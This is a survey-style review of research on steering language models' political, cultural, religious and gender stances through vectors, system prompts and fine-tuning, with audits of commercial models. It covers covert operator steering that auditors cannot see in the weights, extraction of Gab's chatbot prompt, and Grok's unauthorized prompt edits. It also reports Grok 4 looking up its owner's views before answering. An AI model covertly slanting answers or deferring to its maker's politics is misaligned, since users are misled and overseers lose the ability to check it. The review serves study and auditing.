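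Nadeem and colleagues list scores for 32 languages on a scale from −10 (left or libertarian) to 10 (right or authoritarian). Steering moved the score from 2.62 to 0.90 in Zulu, from −2.49 to −0.78 in Portuguese and from −1.10 to −0.37 in English. The score was distinguishable from zero in 14 languages before steering and in seven afterward. Aligned vectors did better than vectors computed separately for each language, with the largest gains in Asian languages.

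Steering shrank the scores by a similar proportion in every language, to between 31 and 44 percent of their original size, and none changed sign. This could mean that the alignment worked as intended, but we would also expect it if steering made the answers less emphatic in general. The scoring counts strong agreement twice as much as mild agreement and scales the result by a classifier's confidence, so a vaguer answer scores closer to zero without being more balanced. Nadeem and colleagues compared their method with other ways of steering toward neutral, but not with a random vector of the same size.

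The method also makes English the standard for every other language. Nadeem and colleagues acknowledge that this may impose an English-centered view of politics, particularly on languages whose speakers are culturally distant from English speakers.

### Why left and right do not carry over

A single score for each language also merges the economic and social axes. A model with economically left and socially authoritarian answers could score zero, just like a centrist. In the United States, economic and social views mostly go together, since one party favors more social spending and legal abortion and the other opposes both. In Poland, the Law and Justice party introduced generous child benefits and also backed tight restrictions on abortion. A vector computed from American politicians can't represent that combination, and using it to steer a model to the right would tend to make the model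 oppose the benefits as well.

The same political label can be left-wing in one place and right-wing in another. In the scheme that Weeber and colleagues used for European statements, support for a "liberal society" counts as left and support for a "liberal economic policy" counts as right. In American usage, "liberal" means left. A vector named "liberal" could therefore push a model's economic views left or right, depending on where the texts came from.

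Party systems also differ in structure. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) used persona prompts to predict votes in a parliament with several party groups instead of two parties. One model, Qwen-72B, was most accurate for center-left and progressive groups and least accurate for groups at both ends of the spectrum. It overestimated how often the conservative ECR group would support environmental proposals. It also never predicted abstention as a group's common line, which a two-sided axis cannot represent. These errors come from prompts, but a steering vector draws on the same knowledge inside the model. Kim and colleagues' probes likewise ranked parties outside the United States much less accurately than American politicians.

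### Cultural values

Researchers who want an axis that applies in many countries often use the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about their beliefs since 1981. Political scientists summarize its results on two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People at the traditional end have strong national pride and believe that God is very important, children should learn obedience and faith, abortion is never justifiable and authority deserves more respect. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression. People at the survival end put security first, say they are not very happy, consider homosexuality never justifiable, would not sign a petition and are wary of trusting others.

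Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, steered three small models along both axes. Models often refuse to answer direct survey questions or pick the middle of the scale, so Dang and colleagues used 600 dilemmas with two options each. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the model supports or opposes the change. They computed differences in means from half of the dilemmas and tested on the other half, measuring the probability the model gave each option.

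The vectors worked in both directions, and reversing the sign reversed the shift. Beyond a strength of about 0.5 to 0.6, further pushing had no additional effect. The vectors were also imprecise. Dang and colleagues measured this as

E = |unintended shift| / |intended shift|

where the unintended shift is movement along the other axis. E averaged 0.72 in Llama, 0.77 in Gemma and 0.81 in Qwen. A push that made Llama one unit more secular thus also moved it about 0.7 units along the survival–self-expression axis.

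Dang and colleagues point out that the two axes are also correlated among real countries (0.474), so the models may have learned a fact about the world. That can explain only part of the coupling. If the axes had equal spread, a correlation of 0.474 would predict a side effect of about 0.47 units, and the vectors produced considerably more. One possible reason is that models learn from a great deal of educated Western writing, which tends to favor the secular and self-expressive ends together.

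The study also tried to move each model toward the average survey position of Denmark, India, Mexico or Vietnam. Prompts alone did not bring Llama significantly closer to any of the four, even when the prompts described a typical citizen's survey answers in detail. Combining the detailed prompt with a vector brought the models significantly closer in 11 of the 12 model-country pairs, though Llama still moved only a little. Steering also reduced accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Gemma, the easiest of the three models to steer, fell from 60.8 to 53.0 percent under the most damaging combination, while Qwen lost about three points.

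Dang and colleagues tested whether the vectors change a model's choice between two options, but not whether they change what it writes at length, which is a very different task. To check the dilemmas, they compared them with direct survey answers from 65 Vietnamese respondents. The answers significantly matched the choices in the dilemmas for six of the ten survey items. For the other four, it's less clear that the dilemma measures the intended value.

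*Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) steered models toward 12 Chinese social values, grouped into national, societal and personal ones, and paired each with a conflicting value. Scores dropped sharply once the steering strength passed 1. One of the models, Mistral-7B, gave different preferences and reasons when it answered the same dilemma in Chinese, English, Japanese and Russian.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) computed vectors for psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as tradition and self-direction. It tested them on Schwartz's questionnaire and on dilemmas that set two values against each other. The dilemmas are the stricter test, since a steered model can endorse every appealing statement on a questionnaire without ranking one value above another.

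The other famous scheme, by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, compares countries on dimensions such as individualism versus collectivism and the acceptance of unequal power. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) traces these dimensions to surveys in many countries and to correlations between countries, so they describe national averages, not individuals. No published experiment appears to steer a model's activations along them. *Don't Box Me In* (2026) represents each country by a "vector" of six Hofstede scores, but this is a list of survey results used as a soft hint about style, not a direction inside the model.

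A second body of work steers models toward a country's local knowledge instead of its values. A steered model asked about breakfast might name a Turkish dish instead of an American one, with no change in its answers about authority or abortion. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a vector for local answers, computed from English prompts, also worked in other languages. A culture's own vector worked better than an average of the other cultures' vectors, so part of each vector is specific to its culture.

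*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) likewise made models' writing fit a chosen country better. It also examined which country their writing fits by default and found that it was the United Kingdom in 26.9 percent of cases. Some vectors in this line of work come from text that differs only in language. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) warns that its own vectors conflate language with culture, because regions that share a language get the same vector, as Mexico and Spain would.

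### Religion

The traditional–secular axis combines religion with abortion, national pride and obedience. A model pushed toward the traditional end may become more patriotic as well as more devout, and its overall score does not separate the two changes. Researchers need different data for an axis that concerns religion alone.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) used sets of two-option questions on 36 behaviors of Llama 2 7B Chat, including subscribing to Christianity and subscribing to Hinduism. The axis for each religion runs from affirming it to denying it. Pushing a model away from Christianity doesn't push it toward anything in particular, since an atheist, a Muslim and someone who never thinks about religion would all deny being Christian.

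Steering worked for only some of the 36 behaviors. Braun found it more reliable when the differences in activations pointed the same way from one question to the next, and when the activations for the two ends were well separated along the resulting vector. Religions may differ in both respects, so success with one religious vector is little evidence that another will work, and each needs to be tested separately.

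A model could also claim a religion, such as Hinduism, without changing its answers on divorce, diet or religious schools. Persona prompts raise the same issue. *Divine LLaMAs* (2024) told models to answer as religious personas, such as "a cultural Catholic", and counted the emotions the models attributed to each. These counts show how models portray believers, which may have little to do with what believers think.

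*Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024) computed vectors from pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences about gender, race and religion. A vector for religious stereotypes concerns what others say about a religious group, so adding it should change how a model talks about Muslims or Christians, but there's no reason to expect the model to adopt either faith.

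*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) offers a better test, though it did not involve steering. It asked commercial models about converting from one religion to another, and then about the reverse. For some pairs of religions, the models were repeatedly more positive about one direction. The paper does not call this bias, because religions differ in how open they are to converts and in what they require of them. The same comparison would work in a steering experiment. A vector toward a faith should make the model more positive about joining it and less positive about leaving it, while a vector that only adds religious vocabulary should do neither.

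### Gender

Gender experiments have mostly steered which gender a text refers to, or a style associated with one gender, rather than opinions about men and women. The World Values Survey has questions on such opinions, including whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. These questions could be used to build an axis from traditional to egalitarian gender roles, but Dang and colleagues' ten items don't include any of them.

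*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) steered Llama-2-7B toward words of the opposite gender. Ordinary activation addition made those words more probable than words of the original gender in 92.6 percent of cases, and a probe could still read a person's profession from the activations as accurately as before. But the probe's accuracy in detecting the original gender rose from 78.1 to 99.3 percent, probably because the method pushed male and female cases in opposite directions, so the direction of the push revealed the original gender. A new method in the same study succeeded in changing the words in 99.2 percent of cases and lowered accuracy in detecting the original gender to 63.3 percent, but accuracy on professions dropped by 6.7 points. These results only cover words such as "he" and "she", and a model can switch pronouns without changing what it says about gender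 roles, such as who should stay at home with children.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) computed a direction between writing styles associated with women and with men. Small pushes toward the style associated with women made the model hedge more, and large pushes broke the text. The researchers judged this from examples, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Prompts come closest to steering attitudes about gender. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024) told models to use language that is "inclusive," language "in line with traditional values," or language that reflects biological differences between men and women, and then examined the nouns they chose for people's jobs. These instructions take competing positions in a real dispute, but the dispute is over wording, and someone can write "firefighter" and still believe the job is unsuitable for women. Hofstede's dimension of masculinity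 versus femininity has a similarly misleading name. It contrasts achievement and assertiveness with care and quality of life, and does not measure views on equality between the sexes.

Researchers could separate these cases by scoring steered text both for the gender of the people in it and for its stance on a question such as whether mothers of small children should work. A direction for views should change the stance but not the people's gender.

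The most careful study of gender vectors concerns search engines. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models*, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff (2026) examined five models that convert queries and documents into lists of numbers and rank documents by how well their lists match the query's. These models don't write text, but the same method can steer them. They used 118 gender-neutral queries, each with a relevant and an irrelevant document in male, female and neutral versions. For a query about salary negotiation, for example, replacing "he" with "she" in a document should not change its rank.

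Chen and colleagues traced the differences in ranking to the numbers that represent each word at the input and, in most of the models, to a few attention heads in the last layers. They steered at each of these places on a sample of 100 documents. At the input, pushing in either direction shrank the gap between the male and female versions. Pushing along a true gender direction should favor women one way and men the other, so this result looks more like noise, a possibility that Chen and colleagues leave open. At the late attention heads, steering worked as intended, with the strongest push in one direction favoring female versions and the strongest push in the other favoring male ones.

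The same heads also help match a query's words to a document's, so a gender vector at these heads could make search results less relevant, although Chen and colleagues did not measure how much. For a query on when a partner is "too tall," the neutral document contains the word "partner," which gives it an advantage unrelated to gender. Removing the heads' contribution did not close the largest gaps of this kind. The gender vector here changes only which document ranks higher, which is far from expressing a view about gender.

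### From text to images

Some models generate pictures with the same network they use for text. Janus-Pro, an open-weight model from DeepSeek, represents an image as a sequence of tokens, each standing for a small visual element, and predicts them one at a time. A user can add a steering vector at each step, as when the model generates text. Zhang did this with a liberal–conservative direction computed from politicians' names and their DW-NOMINATE scores, not from images.

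Zhang first tested whether such a direction is meaningful for images by using one to score pictures in Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both text and images. Across 550 official portraits of members of Congress, a portrait's average score correlated at 0.54 with the member's voting record. For 1,367 pictures that members had posted on Twitter, each member's average score correlated with their voting record at 0.58. As Zhang notes, the model may simply recognize some of the politicians, and the probe had learned from their names. Among 25,000 ordinary photographs, those of cowboys, cattle and gas stations scored as strongly conservative, while those of crowds, public transit and Pride imagery scored as strongly liberal. Recognizing politicians cannot explain those associations, but the photographs have no political labels to check them against.

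Given the prompt "A politician," Janus-Pro produced softer expressions when steered left, and a stiffer posture and sterner face when steered right. Given "Hillary Clinton," the left-steered image showed Clinton under bright spotlights in a crowd, wearing a high-collared Zhongshan suit, the style associated with Mao Zedong. The right-steered image had darker colors and a black leather jacket. The Zhongshan suit has no connection to how Democrats in Congress vote, so the vector seems to have brought in broader associations with "the left" from the model's training data, including foreign ones.

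However, these are single examples. Zhang does not count how often such changes occur over repeated images or compare them with the effect of a push in a random direction. The Clinton pictures also used a steering strength of 100, while Zhang's text experiments used at most 30. At a strength of 100, some of the change could be distortion that happens to look political.

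## Who can steer a model, and by which route?

Anyone who can message a chatbot can try to steer it with written instructions. Only people who control the model's training or the computer it runs on can use fine-tuning or steering vectors. In most comparisons, though, written instructions move a model at least as far as a vector does.

### Who has which route

A model's developer, the company that trains it, can use every route. An operator, a business that builds an app on someone else's model, can normally write the system prompt and can sometimes fine-tune the model. The user of a hosted chatbot can only write messages and, in some products, save preferences that the software adds to the prompt. A person who downloads an open-weight model has the same routes as the developer, within the limits of their hardware.

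| Route | Who can use it | What it takes | What the app's user sees | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own message | Anyone | Writing | All of it | One conversation |
| System prompt | Developer, operator, anyone with an open-weight model | A few paragraphs of text | Usually nothing | Until someone edits it |
| Fine-tuning | Developer, some operators, anyone with an open-weight model | Dozens to thousands of examples, a powerful graphics processor, some programming | Nothing | Permanent in that copy |
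| Steering vector | Developer, anyone with an open-weight model | Contrasting texts, some programming, trial and error | Nothing | As long as the software adds it |

In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) rated these methods from earlier research. They rated prompting as needing the fewest resources and being the easiest to undo, but small changes of wording can change its effect. Full fine-tuning is reliable but needs a lot of resources and often causes unintended changes in behavior. They rated steering vectors as precise and reversible, but found too little research on how easy they are to use. They call the ratings indicative. The precision rating for steering vectors looks high for cultural steering, given how far Dang and colleagues' vectors also moved models along the axis they were not meant to change.

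Steering with vectors is also the hardest route to detect from outside. Ostermann and colleagues warn that software can apply vectors while a model is running, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for the output. If an operator adds a vector to a public model, an auditor who downloads the same model will find nothing unusual in its weights.

Steering vectors and fine-tuning are less distinct than the table suggests. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that a change to the activations can be viewed as a very small, restricted weight update. In principle, someone could therefore store a steering vector in a copy of a model and share it, and anyone who downloaded that copy could run the steered model without special software.

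### Public toolkits

Several free toolkits handle most of the programming. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's, which covers prompts, weights, activations and the way the software picks tokens from the model's probabilities. To steer with a vector, the user only has to name an open-weight model, supply contrasting examples, and choose a layer and a strength.

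Miehling and colleagues list other tools that work on activations, including TransformerLens, pyvene, EasySteer, EasyEdit2 and Dialz. The website Neuronpedia has an interactive steering feature. The models don't have to be large. Hu and colleagues computed political vectors in eight open-weight models with one to eight billion weights.

Choosing good examples and a suitable strength remains difficult. IBM's toolkit can help with choosing the strength by repeating a test at many strengths. In one demonstration, which made a small model pay more attention to its instructions, a moderate strength worked best. At higher strengths, the answers got worse and the model followed its instructions less well.

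### How vectors compare with prompts

People with an open-weight model can steer it with a prompt or a vector, and the prompt usually works better. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared the two on personality, sentiment and features of language. Prompting did better overall, but vectors matched or beat it on broad traits and fell further behind as the target became more specific. If the same holds for politics, a vector might make a model sound conservative about as well as a prompt would, but do worse at making it defend a particular tariff.

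Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) suggest in *Steer Like the LLM* that the gap arises because a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, while common steering methods don't follow that pattern. They trained small models to imitate what a prompt does at each token. This approach beat existing steering methods and compared well with prompting on two of three sets of tests.

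Prompts alone are not always enough, as Dang and colleagues found when they tried to match Llama's answers to national surveys.

### What a system prompt can do

Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, measured how far a system prompt shifts commercial models' political answers. Over two days in May 2026, they tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max. They wrote 12 personas of 70 to 250 words each, covering four positions (economically left, economically right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three strengths from moderate to radical. Each model responded to 70 political statements ten times under each persona and ten times without one, giving 63,700 answers on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

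The persona accounted for 88 percent of the variance in scores on the economic axis and 93 percent on the social axis, which runs from progress to tradition. The choice of model accounted for 2.5 and 0.7 percent, respectively. Bućan and colleagues caution that the persona figures are high partly because they designed the personas to span the political spectrum.

The share of variance that personas account for depends on how extreme the personas are. Suppose two models always score ten points apart on a 100-point scale, and two personas move their average to 10 and 90. The personas then account for 98 percent of the variance. If milder personas move the average only to 45 and 55, their share drops to 50 percent, although the models are still ten points apart.

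Bućan and colleagues argue that the study's design did not guarantee the low share for model identity, since a model that resisted the personas would have raised it. But extreme personas also shrink that share, as the example shows. A model that resisted every persona would mostly raise a different share, the one for models responding differently to the same persona. That share was 8 percent on the economic axis and 5 percent on the social one, so no model came close to ignoring its instructions. Bućan and colleagues also cite an audit of 26 models that kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire, in which model identity accounted for more than 90 percent. These percentages depend heavily on what each study varied.

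On 100-point scales, the most extreme economic-right persona moved the models 52 points on average, and the most extreme economic-left one moved them 38. Six of the seven models started on the left of the economic axis and had further to move to the right, so the larger shift doesn't mean that they obeyed right-wing instructions more readily. They ended 11 points from the right-hand extreme and 8 from the left-hand one. In DeepSeek, an equally long persona with no political content moved the answers 4 points, compared with an average of 38 for the four extreme ones, so the personas' length did not cause the shifts.

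An operator can use a persona to make a model take sides even if the model is usually neutral without one. The models chose "neutral" 38 percent of the time without a persona and 2 percent of the time under the radical economic-left persona. Qwen was neutral in 82 percent of its default answers, yet it was one of the two models whose answers shifted most.

System prompts have limits. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the radical left persona than under the middle-strength one. Safety training could explain this, but so could a quirk of the prompt or questionnaire.

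Models also had trouble combining views that seldom go together in American politics. In a smaller follow-up, Bućan and colleagues asked for economic and social positions at once. All seven models came closer to the left-progressive and right-traditional targets than to the other two combinations. An operator who wanted the Polish mix of generous benefits and traditional values would get a less faithful result than one who wanted an American conservative. This may be partly an effect of the questionnaire, because its items link the economic and social axes.

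The forced choice between five answers probably exaggerates all of these movements, because a model that would write three balanced paragraphs on a wealth tax has to pick a side or say "neutral." The audit's results also apply to operators and platforms rather than ordinary users, who don't write the system prompt.

### What a user's arguments can do

Alali and colleagues ran experiments that are closer to what users do. They asked nine models about 24 issues, most of them outside American politics, such as Kashmir, Crimea and the treatment of workers in the Gulf. They then asked again in four ways: after giving an opposing argument, after giving arguments for both sides, with the question reversed, and in a local language.

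In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, none of this changed the model's stance. Grok-3-mini held its stance best and changed it on only five issues. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, changed its stance on 19. A brief opposing argument by itself reversed this many of each model's 24 stances:

| Model | Stances reversed |
|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 3 |
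| Llama 3 8B | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 |
| o3-mini | 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 14 |

GPT-5's first answer was that a demand for democracy was the main cause of the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in 2010. After a short counterargument, its answer was that democracy was not the main motivation. DeepSeek's answer was that China does not violate human rights in Xinjiang, and this did not change when the question included a counterargument. However, two of the four methods did change its overall stance on that issue.

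Mistral's 14 reversals overstate how persuadable it is. Rewording the direct question produced contradictory answers on 11 issues, which means many of its stances were already unstable. But the arguments were only about a sentence long, and better ones might have changed more answers.

Most of the larger models changed few stances in response to an argument, while the audited models shifted a lot when given a persona. The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, so their effect sizes aren't directly comparable. One likely reason for the contrast is that a persona specifies which answer to give, while an argument leaves the model free to disagree.

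### When a small push is enough

The account by Bigelow and colleagues, in which text in the prompt acts as evidence and a vector changes the starting odds, also predicts when a model will switch sides. "Belief" in this account means the probability that the model assigns to one way of behaving. The model's log odds of showing a trait are

log odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the starting value, m is the steering strength and N is the number of examples of the trait in the prompt. The constant a sets how much the vector counts, γ sets how much the examples count, and α makes each further example count for less than the one before.

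With invented values of b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the last term is the square root of N. Without a vector, the model needs 36 examples before the trait becomes more likely than not. A vector that adds 2 to the log odds lowers this to 16. With 25 examples in the prompt, the probability of the trait is 27 percent without the vector and 73 percent with it. With no examples, it is below 2 percent either way.

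If political steering works this way, a steered model could pass a test of short questions without context and still show a strong political lean once a user supplies partisan text. The formula's predicted switching points correlated at 0.97 with the real ones. But the models were small, and the prompts supplied evidence through example answers rather than written instructions. The pattern failed with very strong vectors, and steering had no clear effect in another model, Phi-4-mini.

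### Fine-tuning on purpose and by accident

Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) showed early on, in *PoliTune*, that fine-tuning a chatbot toward an ideology takes few resources. They started with posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and from left-leaning Reddit forums. They used a larger model, Llama 3 70B, to filter the posts, write questions that the posts could answer, and write two answers to each question, one on the desired side and one on the other. This produced 2,800 examples for the right and 2,300 for the left.

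Agiza and colleagues used these examples to train Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to prefer one answer over the other. They adjusted only a small set of added weights, so a single data-center graphics processor was enough. The models moved in the intended direction on the Political Compass Test and in ratings by GPT-4. Training on text without the question-and-answer format was much less effective.

The ratings are weak evidence, however, because they rest on five prompts, one of which appears twice, all about the model's ideology, the Republican Party, Donald Trump or Bernie Sanders. A model could learn to praise Trump without changing what it writes about rent control. Some of the output was also confused, as when a Mistral model trained to lean left described itself as a libertarian who believes in the rule of law.

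Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a hosted OpenAI model, on 200 economics questions with right-leaning answers in dry academic prose. The answers were factually defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation. The model then moved right on criminal justice, the environment and even everyday tastes, none of which the training data covered. Fine-tuning on left-leaning answers to the same questions moved the model left.

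The model trained on right-leaning economics expressed extreme views in 28 percent of its answers to eight open questions about its opinion of various groups of people, while the original model never did.

An operator could cause such a shift without meaning to. Graham and colleagues also trained the model on 50 pieces of workplace advice that attributed individual problems to wider structures. This moved it left on unrelated topics about 90 percent as far as the left-leaning economics training did. Even training on their "balanced" economics answers moved it somewhat to the right.

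A prompt containing five of the training examples reproduced most of the shift that fine-tuning caused on economics. On other topics, the prompt usually shifted the model in the same direction as fine-tuning, but by less. An operator can therefore use a prompt to preview what fine-tuning might do without training the model, but the preview will miss some of the side effects.

A language model scored most of these answers, and its own slant could distort the measured size of the shifts. A multiple-choice version that didn't need a model to score it showed the same pattern. On a separate set of opinion-survey questions, the partisan score changed little, from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. The shifts were also smaller in Gemma 3, an open-weight model. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data removed most of the rightward shift but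 only about half of the leftward one.

OpenAI is closing this route into its models, and gave notice in May 2026 that it would restrict new fine-tuning jobs from January 6, 2027. Active customers can train until that date, and models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying model, according to the notice quoted in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a post on its user forum. Microsoft has extended fine-tuning of the older GPT-4o for its current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). People who download open-weight models don't depend on either company's decision.

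### Grok and chatbots with a declared side

The best-known cases of political steering in a commercial product involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also answers users on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up alleged violence against white people in South Africa. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that these remarks were unrelated to what users had asked and that the problem lasted a few hours.

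xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, in a statement quoted in Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*. The company didn't name the person. It had given the same kind of explanation in February 2025, when Grok briefly censored sources critical of Musk and Donald Trump, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

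After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to have a team monitor the answers around the clock, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Users had noticed the unauthorized change quickly because "white genocide" kept turning up in unrelated conversations. An instruction that tilted only the answers about South Africa would have been much harder to spot.

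In July 2025 Grok 4 showed a slant that xAI attributed to the model's reasoning, not to an instruction, in an explanation that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison, 2025). When users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that it was made by xAI, and it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic. xAI then added a line to the system prompt that told Grok to rely on its own analysis. Outsiders could read that line because xAI had begun to publish its prompts. However, a published prompt doesn't reveal what the model learned in training, and users can't easily check that it is the one running.

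Other companies openly advertise their political leanings. Gab, a social network popular with the American far right, introduced its own chatbots in early 2024. Users soon got the default one, Arya, to print its system prompt, which described climate change as a scam and the 2020 election as rigged. In August 2025, Truth Social launched an AI search tool built on technology from the search company Perplexity. Truth Social can choose the tool's sources. Choosing the sources steers the answers without a partisan persona or any change to the model, because the model bases its answers on the articles the search returns.

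## What does a political steering vector actually capture?

A political steering vector captures whatever consistently differed between the two sets of texts used to make it. That usually includes ideology, but it can also include party names, tone, topic, emotion or a habit of answering "yes". The best evidence that these vectors carry some political content is that they change how a model performs other political tasks. However, the effects vary between models and are sometimes the opposite of what was intended, and vectors for emotions can also change political answers.

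### Rival explanations and how to test them

The habit of answering "yes" shows how easily something unintended gets into a vector. Suppose a researcher computes a vector from yes-or-no statements, and "yes" is the liberal answer to 70 percent of them. The liberal answers are then 70 percent "yes" and 30 percent "no," and the conservative answers are the reverse. Subtracting the conservative average from the liberal one gives

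v = ideology + 0.4(yes − no)

Steering the model to the left therefore also makes it more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether it will rain. Using equal numbers of liberal "yes" and liberal "no" answers removes the extra term, but this may not be enough. According to Braun, Tan and colleagues had found that models favor particular answers, such as "Yes" over "No" or "A" over "B," which partly explained why steering was unreliable even with balanced training data.

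Researchers can test a vector on a task with different wording, where shared vocabulary helps less. They can also compare its effect with that of a push that disrupts the model equally but runs along a random direction, as Sadeghi and Becker did, or along a direction for something unrelated to politics. They can also check what else a push changes, such as tone or accuracy.

Equally strong pushes to the left and right can change a model's answers by different amounts, even when they have opposite effects on the odds. Suppose a model gives the liberal answer 90 percent of the time, or odds of 9 to 1. A leftward push that multiplies the odds by nine raises this to about 99 percent, a change of 9 points. An equally strong rightward push lowers it to 50 percent, a change of 40 points. The changes differ only because the model started out near 100 percent.

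### Transfer to other tasks

Zhang tested transfer directly, using directions computed with Kim and colleagues' method from the names and voting scores of members of Congress. The models were Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In one task, they classified 240 policy statements as biased toward the liberal or the conservative side. GPT-4o-mini had written the statements in the role of 40 real lawmakers, on six issues including abortion and military aid to Israel.

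After a strong push to the left, Llama 2 called most of the statements conservative, but after a strong push to the right, it called them overwhelmingly liberal. The table shows the correlation between steering strength and each model's average verdict for each number of attention heads Zhang changed. A negative value means that pushing the model to the right made it call more statements liberal.

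| Model | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

(The numerical codes that Zhang gives for the verdicts would reverse these signs, but Zhang's explanation of the table and the description of Llama 2's answers both support this reading.)

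Each correlation comes from only seven averages, one for each steering strength, so a correlation between about −0.75 and 0.75 could easily be chance. Ten of the 15 fall outside that range. Even a correlation of −0.99 shows only that the trend was regular, but the shift could still be small.

Zhang suggests that a steered Llama 2 or Qwen judges statements from its new political position, much as a partisan sees bias on the other side. In Llama 3.1, where the effect is mostly reversed, the model may treat political position and perceived bias as the same thing. A simpler explanation is that the vector changes how likely the model is to write the words "liberal" and "conservative." Pushing right would make "conservative" likelier in Llama 3.1. It would make "liberal" likelier in Llama 2 and Qwen, perhaps because conservatives often use that word as a criticism. Having the models answer with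 neutral codes, such as A and B, would help separate these explanations.

The vectors transferred less well to voting. In 40 prompts, Zhang told the models to answer as a liberal or a conservative and asked whether that person would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. With the liberal persona, all three models chose Biden almost regardless of steering. With the conservative persona, Llama 3.1 moved in the expected direction and Qwen hardly moved. Llama 2 chose Biden more often when Zhang steered it to the right.

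Zhang concludes that voting may depend on something other than the liberal–conservative direction, or that the models' training made them resist steering on elections. Bigelow and colleagues' account suggests another reason the liberal persona stayed stable, which is that a vector has little visible effect once the prompt has made one answer nearly certain. This can't explain Llama 2's backward result. Perhaps steering disturbed the model so much that it stopped following the persona and gave its usual answer. A test with a random vector of the same size would help check this, but Zhang doesn't report one in the main text.

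Rewriting provides better evidence of transfer because the model doesn't have to name a side. Zhang asked Llama 2 to make the 240 statements politically neutral, and GPT-5 rated the results. The rewrites leaned further in the direction of the push. In the printed example, about transgender students, the left-steered version added a reference to "systemic oppression," while the right-steered version stressed individual preferences and then became incoherent. Zhang reports that rightward pushes often made the text incoherent. This could reflect the model's training, or a rightward push may have taken the activations further outside their normal range than a leftward push of the same size.

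### Several axes instead of one

A single left–right vector merges opinions that don't always go together. Hu and colleagues give the example of France's National Front, which many people call far right but which supported left-leaning economic policies. They therefore computed separate vectors for four axes from the online political quiz 8values: economic (equality versus market), diplomatic (globe versus nation), civil (liberty versus authority) and societal (progress versus tradition).

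The researchers collected 970 news headlines from AllSides, a website that compares coverage from different political sides, and had GPT-4o comment on them from the left and the right of each axis. This produced about 10,000 statements. They then computed vectors in eight models in three ways: the difference in means, the weights of a logistic probe, and the main direction of variation in the differences between paired statements.

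The vectors for economic equality and civil authority, when computed by the last method, had a similarity of 0.85 in layer 8 of Llama 3 8B and −0.17 in layer 28. Hu and colleagues treat the early overlap as a confusion of left with right, because they class equality as left and authority as right. But the overlap may have a real basis, since both positions call for a more active state. The terms for equality include regulation and a planned economy, and those for authority include regulation, centralization and censorship. Early layers also mostly reflect word choice, and the two sets of terms share some words.

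Using four separate political axes instead of a single left–right axis helped most on unfamiliar text. On new statements similar to their training statements, the four-axis probes classified 92 to 96 percent correctly on average, depending on the model, and the single-axis probe also did well. On statements based on the 8values quiz and an AllSides bias exercise, the four-axis probes stayed accurate but the single-axis probe became less accurate. This suggests that the single-axis probe relied more on features specific to its training statements.

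The four vectors could still contain GPT-4o's style. To produce the statements, Hu and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as an assistant with a given political leaning and to support a particular concept. If GPT-4o writes more warmly with one leaning than with another, that difference becomes part of the vector, even when the data is split by topic.

In their steering examples, they asked Mistral 7B about inheritance as a legitimate form of wealth. The left-steered answer began "I would challenge that statement," and the right-steered one began "That's absolutely right!" A vector that made the model more agreeable could have produced the same opposing answers. At a higher strength, the right-steered text broke down into phrases such as "strongly believe" and "fully support agree agree," with no mention of markets or property.

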